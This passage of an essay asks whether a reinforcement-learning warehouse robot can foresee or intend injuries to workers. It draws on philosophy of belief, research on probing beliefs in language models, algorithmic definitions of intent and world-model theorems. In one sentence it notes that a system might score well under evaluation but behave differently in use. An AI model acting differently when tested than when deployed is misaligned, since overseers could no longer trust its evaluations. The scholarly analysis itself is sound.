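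*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would exclude thermostats by adding the condition that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may dig, climb or wait beside a hole, and "it thinks there is food there" connects these behaviors. A thermostat only switches a boiler on and off, so it has no such range of behavior to unify. The condition also guards against our habit of reading mental states into movement. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Jurors watching a video of a robot could easily do the same.

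Dennett's rule for deciding what a system believes is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who was present and awake while somebody loaded a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. But he probably doesn't know how many people in the room wore glasses, because he had no reason to care. Awkwardly, the rule gives no reason to attribute beliefs about side effects such as injuries to the robot, however many it has caused, because they make no difference to its reward. The rule could attribute such beliefs to a human driver on the same pay, because an injury could matter to her in many ways unrelated to her bonus.

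Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what makes a pattern real. Its example is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some dots wrong. One could describe the picture dot by dot, or say "bars ten dots wide, with these exceptions". The pattern is real if the second description is shorter. Two people may find different short descriptions of the same data, each with its own errors, and Dennett accepts that this can happen with beliefs. He imagines two observers who have both predicted Ella's actions very well over the years, but only one predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, the other can count this as one of his expected errors, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

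Dennett's view is hard to accept in a criminal court. Two experts might predict a robot's behavior equally well on thousands of trips and still disagree about whether it expected the injury on the one trip that matters. Dennett does think an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for example if defending it takes increasingly far-fetched excuses. But a court that adopted his view would have to accept that there is sometimes no answer to whether the robot expected the injury.

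On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which also appeals to no hidden fact, believing something means fitting a stereotype well enough, that is, a cluster of things that believers tend to do, feel and conclude. Someone who believes that an aisle is dangerous tends to slow down in it, feel uneasy there, warn newcomers and agree if asked. Some people fit only half of the stereotype, such as Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. He thinks it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no about what she believes. She is in between, and once we have listed which tendencies she has and which she lacks, there is nothing left to find out. The best argument for his account is that it handles such cases easily.

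The standard objection to defining beliefs by behaviour is that behaviour depends on everything else in a person's mind. A driver who believes the aisle is dangerous will slow down only if she minds hurting people. Schwitzgebel avoids the simplest form of this objection because his stereotype includes feelings and inferences as well as outward acts. But a critic can still complain that his account explains little, because if believing in the danger partly consists in tending to slow down, saying that the driver slowed down because she believed in it doesn't add much.

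### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine meant to show that no behaviour, however good, is enough for intelligence. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. The machine stores the list. When somebody types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It could reply sensibly in this way for the whole hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the intelligence behind its replies is the programmers'.

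Block extends the idea to robots. If a robot's eyes deliver grids of black and white dots, the number of things it could see in a given time is also finite, so programmers could in principle store a response to each. The list would be enormous, since a grid of only 10 by 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, and two grids in a row have about 10⁶⁰. Suppose a warehouse robot built this way sounds its horn at corners, slows down near workers and answers "yes" at once when asked whether somebody could get hurt. It would show all the outward signs that Duff associates with actual knowledge of a risk. Yet it would have no expectation about the worker in front of it, because it would only be following a response its programmers had stored after considering what a careful driver would do in such a case.

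*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that a lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The size of the table is also relevant. Dennett notes that small additions to what a system must handle tend to multiply its complexity, and infers that brains must use compact, general principles. If he is right, competence across a wide range of situations is good evidence that a system uses such principles, because nobody could build a large enough table. Competence at a narrow task is much weaker evidence, since a choice between two routes fits in a table with two entries.

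Block does not require intelligent machines to work as people do. He would accept intelligent Martians whose minds work on quite different principles, and he says that a machine that learns and solves problems for itself would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it. The warehouse robot learned the two values in its table from experience, so the table does not simply reproduce its engineers' intelligence, as Block's machine does. But the robot lacks the richness of processing that Block thinks intelligence needs, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that richness is.

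### Belief as something inside

Jerry Fodor held that a belief is a sentence in the head, written in an inner code he called the language of thought. A person who believes that the robot hit the worker has a brain structure with parts that stand for the robot, the hitting and the worker. This would explain why anyone who can think that thought can also think that the worker hit the robot. It would also explain how a physical organ can reason, because the brain could derive one sentence from another by their shapes, much as a computer does. Dennett, who was sympathetic but unconvinced, sums up the case for the theory as "what else could it be?", since a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations and human language is the only system of representation we know that can do this.

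The main objection is that behaviour can follow a rule that is not written down anywhere. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, but the wing doesn't contain a statement of them. Dennett liked to quote a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to the program's opponents, but nothing in the code expressed that thought. Model-free training can easily produce such cases. A policy may avoid crowded aisles as if it believed they were slow, even though no part of the network represents that claim.

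Fred Dretske's test for belief depends less on a state's structure and more on its learning history. For Dretske, an inner state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it indicates. Indicating something is not enough, since tree rings indicate a tree's age but the tree has no beliefs about its age. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when a predator is near, and running away in that state keeps the animal alive. Learning then makes the state trigger running because the state indicates predators. This account is attractive because what the belief is about helps explain what the animal does.

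Dretske's is the easiest of these accounts to apply to a trained policy, because reward connects the policy's states to the wheels. It also counts against expecting a policy to foresee side effects. If injuries carry no penalty, training won't connect a state to the wheels for indicating injuries. If training connects a state to the wheels because injuries cause delays, then on Dretske's account the state represents a delay.

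Critics answer that a learning history rarely settles what a state represents. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets, so the state that triggers its tongue might mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". Collisions, injuries and delays mostly happened together during the deep network's training, so its state might likewise represent any of them. The account also has trouble with beliefs that have never affected behavior, such as a driver's belief, from a leaflet she once read, that a certain kind of floor is slippery.

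### Whether belief requires language

Donald Davidson thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs. In one of his examples, a dog chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree, an oak, and we naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up that oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is unclear what would make it true or false that the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson argued that believing anything about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, and that there is no good reason to attribute these to a creature without speech. He also argued that a believer must understand that its beliefs can be wrong. This requires the concept of belief, which he thought a creature could get only by talking to others about a world they share.

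Small children are a problem for this argument because they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. Stich (1978) points out in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that toddlers will agree with something they believe but often cannot answer the question "Do you believe that?"

Work on animals raises similar doubts. In experiments that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, scrub jays hid peanuts and worms, which they prefer. Birds that had learned that worms go bad searched for worms after four hours but for peanuts after five days. This behavior is hard to describe without saying that the birds had some idea of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Davidson could reply that a bird can be sensitive to all this without grasping that it might be mistaken, but he would then have to explain why belief requires that grasp. *Against Intellectualist Theories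 of Belief* argues that philosophers tend to overestimate how sophisticated verbal states are and underestimate non-verbal ones, so the two are equally good candidates for belief.

If Davidson was right, neither robot can foresee anything, and nothing that researchers might find in the network would change this.

### Information that is not yet belief

Even in people, much of the information that guides behaviour is not belief. Stich gives the example of an experiment on depth perception. Each eye sees a grid of random dots, and if the two grids are identical, the picture looks flat. If the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one grid, the patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer believes that the patch looks nearer or farther but doesn't know why. Something in her visual system must have registered the size of the shift, yet it would be odd to say that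 she had a belief about it. Stich calls such states *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. Whatever stores the grammar of a person's native language is probably another example.

He distinguishes them from beliefs in two ways. The first is access to consciousness. A normal, cooperative, attentive adult who believes something can say so when asked, and even if she is paralysed or lying, she can become aware of the belief. The viewer cannot become aware of the shift on her retinas, however attentive she is.

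The second mark is what Stich calls inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable other beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule does belong, you will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the part of your brain that handles speech, you will not draw this conclusion, even though in some sense you have both pieces of information. Subdoxastic states can affect beliefs, but only in a few fixed ways.

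A third example is closer to the problem of foresight. Men looked at two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils, and found her more attractive in the retouched one. They generally couldn't say what the difference was, though some might have noticed it if asked about the pupils. Stich doubts that they believed all along that the pupils were larger. Asking a person for her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she already had, but he thinks that asking about the pupils would start the process of forming one. A driver who says "yes, of course" when asked whether she might hit somebody could be in either position. We would need to know whether the information had been affecting her other thoughts before she was asked.

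Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the retina, and that states used in inference are beliefs. Stich largely agrees about the inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He adds that calling all these states beliefs would just leave psychologists needing a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with freely. A later essay, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers states that have only one of these two features. It describes someone who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle holds, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken.

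Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in one layer of the deep network that appears whenever the robot is about to strike a worker. The network uses it to tighten the robot's grip so that the parcel doesn't slip, but the pattern has no effect on the route, the speed or the horn. The robot contains a prediction of the impact and acts on it. But only the system that controls the grip can use the prediction, just as only the visual system can use the shift of the dots, so by Stich's second mark it is not a belief. It would be a better candidate for belief if it also slowed the robot down, changed its estimated time of arrival and combined with new information. For instance, if the robot received a message that any accident would close the aisle for the day, it should choose another route for its remaining deliveries without having to experience a closure first.

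Consciousness is harder to use as a test for belief in a machine. A paralysed person may be unable to report a belief she has, but the robot was built without any means of reporting what its network contains. Stich is reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature inaccessible to awareness. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* discusses whether a creature with no consciousness could still have cognitive states such as beliefs. If it could not, an engineer's measurements would be of little use until someone settled whether networks are conscious. A more practical test is whether the information reaches the parts of the system that make decisions or produce reports. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, but a probe that prints "collision likely" informs the researchers without making the information any more available to the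 robot.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what researchers should look for inside a language model before they call something a belief. A model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it believes. Researchers can offer a person money to reveal how likely she thinks something is, but a language model has no use for money. They can, however, see and alter everything inside the model.

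Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained only to predict text could still have beliefs. They say critics who deny this confuse the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things. The same could happen to a system trained only for reward. They propose four conditions for counting a state as a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

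*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right on matters where the system ought to be right. For probabilities, one measure of error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an injury as 1 and no injury as 0. If a worker is in the aisle on half of the robot's trips, and the robot injures someone on 40% of those trips and on none of the others, the overall risk is 20%. An inner state that always stood for 20% would have an average error of 0.16. A state that stood for 40% when a worker was there and 0% otherwise would have an average error of 0.12, and would look much more like an expectation about this particular trip.

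A probe's accuracy alone can mislead. Earlier researchers had built probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not". The probes had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original examples. A probe for injury might similarly detect only that a person is nearby. One could check this by testing the probe when workers stand close to the robot but behind a steel barrier.

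*Coherence* means that the system's estimates fit together. The probabilities of injury and no injury should add up to 100%. If only a collision can injure anyone, an injury should never be rated more likely than a collision. If each of two independent trips carries a 20% risk of injury, the risk of at least one injury should be 36%. The estimate should stay the same if the camera films the same scene from another angle. Davidson went further and held that isolated "beliefs" that fail to fit with others are not beliefs.

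*Uniformity* means researchers can read the state the same way across different subjects. A probe trained on the short aisle should also work at the loading bay. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include this condition partly because it is useful to researchers. It would be a strange requirement in law, because a cook who understood the danger of hot oil only in his own kitchen could still foresee a burn there.

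*Use* means that the system relies on the state as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this with an *intervention*, in which they change the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain asks a language model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

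This test has a serious gap when applied to side effects. If an injury subtracted 15 from the robot's reward, raising its inner estimate of the risk should make it take the detour. If an injury doesn't affect the reward, raising the estimate should make no difference to the route, even if the robot is certain that somebody will be hurt. A reckless human driver who expected an injury but didn't care would also carry on. So if an intervention doesn't change the route, the robot may still have expected an injury. Researchers would have to test some other decision that an expected injury would affect, such as when to sound the horn or what arrival time to announce.

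They could create one by retraining the robot with a penalty for injuries, but the result might be hard to interpret. If the pattern starts to steer the robot after retraining, it may have been an expectation all along, or retraining may have turned it into one, just as asking the men about the pupils would have made them form a belief. The legal question is what the robot expected on the day of the accident.

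In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies the four conditions to representations of emotion in language models. Zare notes that a change in behaviour after an intervention may establish only a weak form of use, because it shows that the state has some effects but not the full range one would expect. For example, if researchers strengthen a pattern in the robot and the robot brakes, the pattern may be a prediction of injury or a trigger for the brakes.

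### Two robots compared

Neither robot loses reward when it injures someone. For each account, the table shows whether each robot would count as believing, as it enters the short aisle, that someone may be injured.

| Account | Robot with a value table | Robot with a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | Only if assuming the belief helps to predict what the robot does |
| Dispositional stereotype | No | In between, if it has some of a believer's tendencies |
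| Block's limit on inner processing | No | Not if it merely looks up stored responses |
| Language of thought | No | Only if it contains a structure that stands for a worker being injured |
| Indicator put to work by learning | No | Only if training gave a state control because it indicated injuries |
| Language and a concept of belief | No | No |
| Integration and access | No | Only if the prediction is widely available inside (and, strictly, conscious) |
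| Four conditions | No | Depends on what probes and interventions find |

On all of these accounts, the first robot has no belief about anyone getting hurt, because its two numbers would be the same if the aisle were empty. A penalty for injuries would not change this, since the robot's number for the aisle would still be the same whether or not anyone was in its way. Dennett might still credit it with believing that the short aisle leads to more reward, but that is not a belief about injuries.

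At least three things inside the deep network could explain why it slows down around people. It may have learned only that a person-shaped patch in the camera image goes with low reward at high speed. It may predict that it will hit the person and lose time. Or it may predict that the person will be hurt. In all three cases, the robot would drive the same way on an ordinary day. Dennett and Schwitzgebel could tell the cases apart only by what the robot would do in unusual situations, such as when a collision would hurt somebody without causing any delay. Fodor, Dretske, Stich, Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know what was inside the network.

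If the network predicts anything, training on its reward most likely taught it to predict the collision and the lost time. It would then resemble the gas-meter thief in *Cunningham*, who may have foreseen the damage but not the injury.

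## Definitions of intent and foresight written for algorithms

Prosecutors and engineers deciding whether a robot intended or foresaw an injury need conditions they can check, even while philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several sets since 2018. Some depend on the agent's own forecast of what its action will cause, which a model-free agent may not have. Others replace the forecast with something an outsider can calculate or observe.

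### Direct and oblique intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, built a set of conditions from English and American criminal law. Ashton thought that definitions based on psychology or ethics would give programmers less protection from legal action. An agent directly intends a result if, at the time it acts:

1. it could have done something else;
2. it is capable of observing or inferring the result;
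3. by its own estimate, the action can cause the result; and
4. it aims at the result or, by its own estimate, some other action was less likely to cause it.

An intended result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill his target. Ashton also counts any necessary step towards an intended result as directly intended.

The warehouse robot with a table of two values could have taken the detour. If each injury it causes lowers its reward by 5, it even has a crude way of observing injuries. But it has no estimate of whether driving down the aisle can cause an injury, so by this definition it does not directly intend one, with or without the penalty.

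The last part of the definition, which Ashton calls *implicit aim*, is too broad. Ashton defends it with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, and who can hardly deny meaning any harm. But it also covers a human driver who steers the robot from another room and takes the short aisle, knowing that it carries a 20% risk of injury and the detour carries none. She has an alternative that she knows is safer, she can see injuries through the camera, and she thinks that her route can cause one. Under the definition, she would directly intend the injury, although English law would call her reckless. Ashton accepts that the clause needs care, but mainly worries about cases in which no safer action exists.

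An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it intends some other result and, by its own estimate, the side effect is almost certain to follow from either the action or the intended result. Ashton illustrates this with a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb is unreliable, the passengers' deaths are not almost certain to follow from planting it, but he still obliquely intends them because they are almost certain to follow if it explodes as he hopes. This is true even if the police have sold him a fake that cannot explode, because the definition uses his own estimate.

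At a 20% risk, neither the robot nor the human driver obliquely intends an injury. Suppose instead that the aisle is so crowded that 99 trips in 100 hurt somebody. The driver obliquely intends the injuries if they know this and carry on. The robot never estimates the chance of an injury, whether or not its reward includes a penalty for injuries. With no penalty, its value for the aisle stays at 10 and it keeps going. With a penalty of 5, the value falls to 5.05 and the robot learns to take the detour.

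Ashton suggests that oblique intent should be easier to prove in an algorithm than direct intent, because nobody has to identify the algorithm's aim. The reverse is true for a model-free agent, because engineers can read its aim from the reward function but may not find any forecast of what its actions would cause. Ashton notes that these agents might not explicitly predict the results of their actions, yet includes among the minimum requirements for intent that an agent have its own causal model.

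### Intention without side effects

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) instead start from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends a result if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that result. Their definition assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and a utility to every possible outcome, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

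To check whether the agent took action a in order to affect some outcome, one fixes the outcome at whatever a would have produced and looks for an alternative action a′ that is now at least as good:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under a

If there is one, and no smaller set of outcomes would pass the same test, the agent intended to affect that outcome. By this test, a surgeon whose patient dies still intended to affect whether the patient lived. The full definition therefore also requires the intended result to be the best one the agent thought possible.

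If the detour took no longer than the short aisle, it would earn the robot 10, at least as much as the short aisle does, so the robot intended to affect the delivery time. If both routes carried a 20% risk of injury, the short aisle would still earn more than the detour, by 10 to 8 with no penalty for injuries and by 9 to 7 with a penalty of 5. The robot therefore did not choose the short aisle in order to injure anyone.

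An outsider has to supply some of these figures from the reward function, because the robot's table has no entry for a detour that takes no extra time. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises a similar problem with the plane bomber example, where the definition may require a utility for situations that could never arise, such as an insurer paying out for a plane that did not explode.

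Ashton's main complaint is that this account never treats a side effect as intended, so the bomber does not intend his passengers' deaths. The proposed remedy is a threshold C, which a court would presumably set close to 1. If an agent takes action a intending result y, it obliquely intends side effect x if either of these is true:

P(x | a) > C

P(x | a, y) > C

If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding and an explosion would kill everyone, the first probability is 0.015 and the second is 1.

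Both formulas use the agent's own probabilities and leave out its utilities. This makes them hard to apply to a model-free agent, because a value table stores something like utilities but no probabilities of particular results.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less strict about whose probabilities to use when they define blame. They calculate an action's blameworthiness for a bad outcome by taking how much more likely it made the outcome than an alternative would have, and multiplying this by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and N sets how far cost can serve as an excuse. If the detour's extra time counts as a cost of 2 and N is 20, the robot's blameworthiness is 0.2 × 18/20, or 0.18. This calculation uses the warehouse's injury rate because the robot has no estimate of its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow such substitutions. We can judge a drunk driver who sincerely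 thinks he is safe, or a doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug, by the probabilities they should have had, which makes this kind of blame closer to negligence than to foresight.

| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The agent could have acted differently | Outside facts |
| The agent can observe or infer the result | Outside facts about its sensors and design |
| The agent aims at the result | Outside facts, if the reward function states the aim |
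| The action can cause the result | The agent's own estimate |
| Another action was less likely to cause the result | The agent's own estimate |
| The side effect is almost certain | The agent's own estimate |
| Another action would be as good with the outcome held fixed | The agent's own probabilities and utilities |
| The action made a bad outcome more likely (for blame) | The agent's own probabilities, or those it should have had |

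### Comparing a policy with the best and worst alternatives

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a method that needs no forecast from the agent. Investigators first build a Markov decision process, which is a model of the agent's surroundings made up of states, actions and a transition function. They then use a technique called probabilistic model checking to calculate three probabilities of the harmful event: the highest that any reasonable policy could produce, the lowest, and the one that the agent's actual policy produces. These give two measures:

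scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The quotient ranges from 0, when no policy would have made the event less likely, to 1, when none would have made it more likely. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. They drew no conclusion if the scope of agency was below 0.5.

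A simulated car hit a pedestrian on a crossing, on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view. Its quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because even the best driving could not have changed the odds much. The researchers generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour, and averaged the results. After 21 scenarios, the scope was 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which they took as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. A second car's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the results were still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A third car had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention.

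In the warehouse, the highest risk of injury is 0.2, in the short aisle, and the lowest is 0, on the detour. The robot takes the short aisle, so its quotient is 1, but its scope of agency is only 0.2. Suppose an investigator adds a scenario with a busier aisle, in which 80% of trips injure someone. The average scope rises to 0.5 and the quotient is still 1, which under this method is evidence that the robot was acting to injure people. The result is the same whether the penalty for an injury is 0 or 5, because the robot has the same policy in both cases.

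The result would differ for a robot that could see how busy the aisle was and had learned a separate value for each situation. With a penalty of 5, a busy aisle would be worth 6, so this robot would take the detour instead. Its average quotient would fall to 0.5, which is inconclusive. Without the penalty, it would drive into the crowd and keep its quotient of 1. Extra scenarios can therefore show whether a policy responds to the danger.

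But failing to respond to a danger is different from aiming at it. If the investigator moved all the workers to the detour, the unpenalized robot would still take the short aisle, now empty, and its quotient would drop to 0. The verdict depends heavily on which scenarios the investigator includes.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the agent's beliefs, and claim only that it provides incomplete evidence of intention. It provides even weaker evidence of foresight, because a policy that had never represented a worker would get the same quotient as one that predicted every injury and chose the same route.

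### Intention without prediction

To explain how a model-free agent could intend a result it cannot predict, Ashton and Franklin first note that people often act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. A trained policy similarly maps a situation to a learned action. The law also does not excuse people merely for acting quickly and without reflection. Someone who kills after losing control under provocation is still guilty, though possibly of a lesser crime.

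Ashton and Franklin then use reward in place of desire and training history in place of belief, as described earlier. They suspect that this stretches the meaning of belief too far, so they turn to another of Duff's tests, the *test of failure*. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if, when it acts, it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Since a value function already contains the reward the agent expects, they suggest testing for disappointment, meaning a result that falls short of that expectation.

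They leave the details open, but the robot's learning rule provides an obvious measure, r − Q, the reward received minus the reward expected. If the parcel never arrives and the robot gets 0 instead of 10, the difference is −10, so the robot intended the delivery. If injuries carry no penalty, a trip without one returns the expected 10, so the absence of an injury is not a disappointment. If the penalty for an injury is 5, a harmless trip returns 10, more than the 9 the robot expects. By this test, neither version of the robot intends to injure anyone, which is the correct result.

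The test of failure cannot establish whether an actor foresaw the injury, however. The human driver's trip would not be a failure if nobody got hurt, but she may still know that somebody will. To decide whether she is reckless, a court has to consider what she believed. For the robot, it would have to consider the training history, which an unrewarded injury did not affect. The test therefore does not extend Ashton and Franklin's argument, which covers aims and means, to unrewarded side effects.

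Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent can perhaps be called intentional only in combination with its training environment. A policy comes with no explanation of its choices, so anyone judging its intent would need the data or the simulator that produced it. Dretske also used learning history to settle what an inner state is about, and this seems reasonable for aims. A training record might establish that fast deliveries strengthened the robot's preference for the short aisle, which would help interpret a preference that is in the robot.

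The same record also contains about 200 injuries in 1,000 trips. Counting those as part of what the robot knows would give it information it never had, much like crediting the driver with the contents of the safety manager's log. Suppose engineers train one robot in a crowded warehouse and another in an empty one, with no penalty for injuries, and both end up with the values 10 and 8. If the training environment counted as part of the agent's knowledge, only the first robot would foresee an injury when the two later entered the same aisle, even though nothing inside them would differ. A test that separates them is not about what the actor itself expected, so it is not subjective in the sense Ashton earlier required.

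The premise that these agents cannot predict is also open to doubt, because it is based on how engineers design and train them, and researchers have found signs of learned planning in some model-free networks. A network that could predict injuries would contradict Ashton and Franklin's premise but strengthen their conclusion, because it would have its own estimate and nobody would need to treat its training history as a belief. This would help only with results that the network predicts. A robot might plan its path several turns ahead and predict where every parcel will end up without predicting what happens to a worker it hits.

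### Observable substitutes for a mental state

Two proposals from 2026 avoid the question of what the machine itself expected. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) hold that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, and would use evidence about the system to prove the fault of the people behind it. The system's goals serve as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care those people took. For example, if a system's logs recorded a high risk of harm, its developer could not credibly call the harm unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang would also hold developers responsible for knowing about risks that appear in the training data.

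The robot's table contains no predictions of risk, even though many injuries were recorded during its training. If the designers also subtracted 5 for each injury, they must have expected that injuries could happen, even though the robot did not. The penalty is therefore much better evidence of the designers' foresight than of the robot's.

Mukherjee and Chang cite the American judge Learned Hand's formula for assessing care, under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The detour has a burden of 2 per trip and the probability of injury is 0.2, so the company would be careless if an injury counted for more than 10 on the same scale. This is also the penalty above which the robot would have learned to take the detour. A court could find the company careless without any evidence of what the robot represented,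 but without that evidence it could not say whether the robot foresaw the injury.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor to decide how closely people should supervise it. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment (how well it sticks to a plan) and coherence. A system scores 0 for foresight if its choices are purely reactive, 2 if it identifies the direct results of its actions, and 4 if it reliably compares several possible futures. The average of the five scores determines its overall level, also from 0 to 4.

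This average gives foresight the same weight as each of the other four scores. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, which puts it at level 3, the second highest, even though it anticipates nothing. Evaluators could report the five scores separately, but the scores would still describe the system's general behaviour, not whether it expected a particular injury on a particular trip.

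Chiappetta and Mahari rely only on behaviour so that outsiders can test systems whose owners will not let them look inside. They have not yet validated the test, and they warn that a system might score well under evaluation but behave differently in use. The robot with a value table would score 0 for foresight whether or not it was penalised for injuries. The robot with a deep network might score 2, because it slows down near people and so appears to anticipate the direct result of hitting one. It would also score 2 if it had only learned to associate speed near people with low reward.

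## Theorems on what a capable policy must encode

Several researchers have proved that an agent with wide enough abilities must carry accurate information about what its actions cause, however engineers trained it. If a robot does only one job, its behaviour may never show whether it predicts injuries. But if a delivery robot could do thousands of different jobs and met the conditions of these theorems, people could tell whether it held information about injuries without inspecting its network.

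### Competence at many goals

Most of this work builds on *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and a transition function that never changes. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A realistic warehouse would break this last assumption unless its states left out who had died, because a robot that has killed a worker cannot return to a state in which he is alive.

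The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it receives a goal as input and chooses its actions based on it. A goal can consist of several sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. For example, "Collect the parcel, deliver it, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

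The agent can be imperfect, but its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.04 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can approximate the transition function by giving such an agent goals and seeing how it responds.

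The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that entering the short aisle injures somebody, and that each trip injures at most one person. The observer gives a robot with a green lamp and a red lamp the goal of either flashing green and then making ten trips down the aisle with at most k injuries, or flashing red and then making ten trips with more than k. The robot can't affect what happens once it enters the aisle, so the only decision that matters is which lamp to flash, and a competent robot will flash the lamp paired with the more likely result.

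If the risk of injury on each trip is 20%, the chance of no injuries in ten trips is 11% and the chance of at most one is 38%, so the robot flashes red at k = 0 and k = 1. The chance of at most two is 68%, so it switches to green at k = 2. The observer divides 2 by 10 and gets 0.2. No one has to be injured, because the observer needs only the robot's first action for each k. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the whole transition function.

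### Common and rare dangers

The estimate is rarely this exact. If P is the true probability of a result and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error falls slowly as goals get deeper, and halving it takes goals about four times as deep. Greater depth can also offset a higher failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals about 470 steps deep must encode the environment as accurately as one with a 4% failure rate on goals 50 steps deep.

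For this second agent, (n − 1)(1 − δ) is 49 × 0.96, or 47.04. If the risk of injury is 20%, 2P(1 − P) is 0.32, and the square root of 0.32/47.04 is about 0.08.

| True probability of injury | Largest error at depth 50 | Estimate lies between | Largest error at depth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 and 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 and 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 and 1 | 0.006 |

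The error is the same size for a 1% risk as for a 99% risk, but it matters more legally for the 1% risk. In an aisle so crowded that 99 trips in 100 hurt somebody, the estimate must be at least 0.97. A robot that met the theorem's conditions would therefore have to encode that an injury was nearly certain, as oblique intent requires. If the risk is 1%, the estimate may be 0, the same as for an aisle with no danger. Recklessness can easily involve risks this small. At 1,000 trips a day, a 1% risk means about ten injuries a day, which a slightly quicker delivery would hardly justify.

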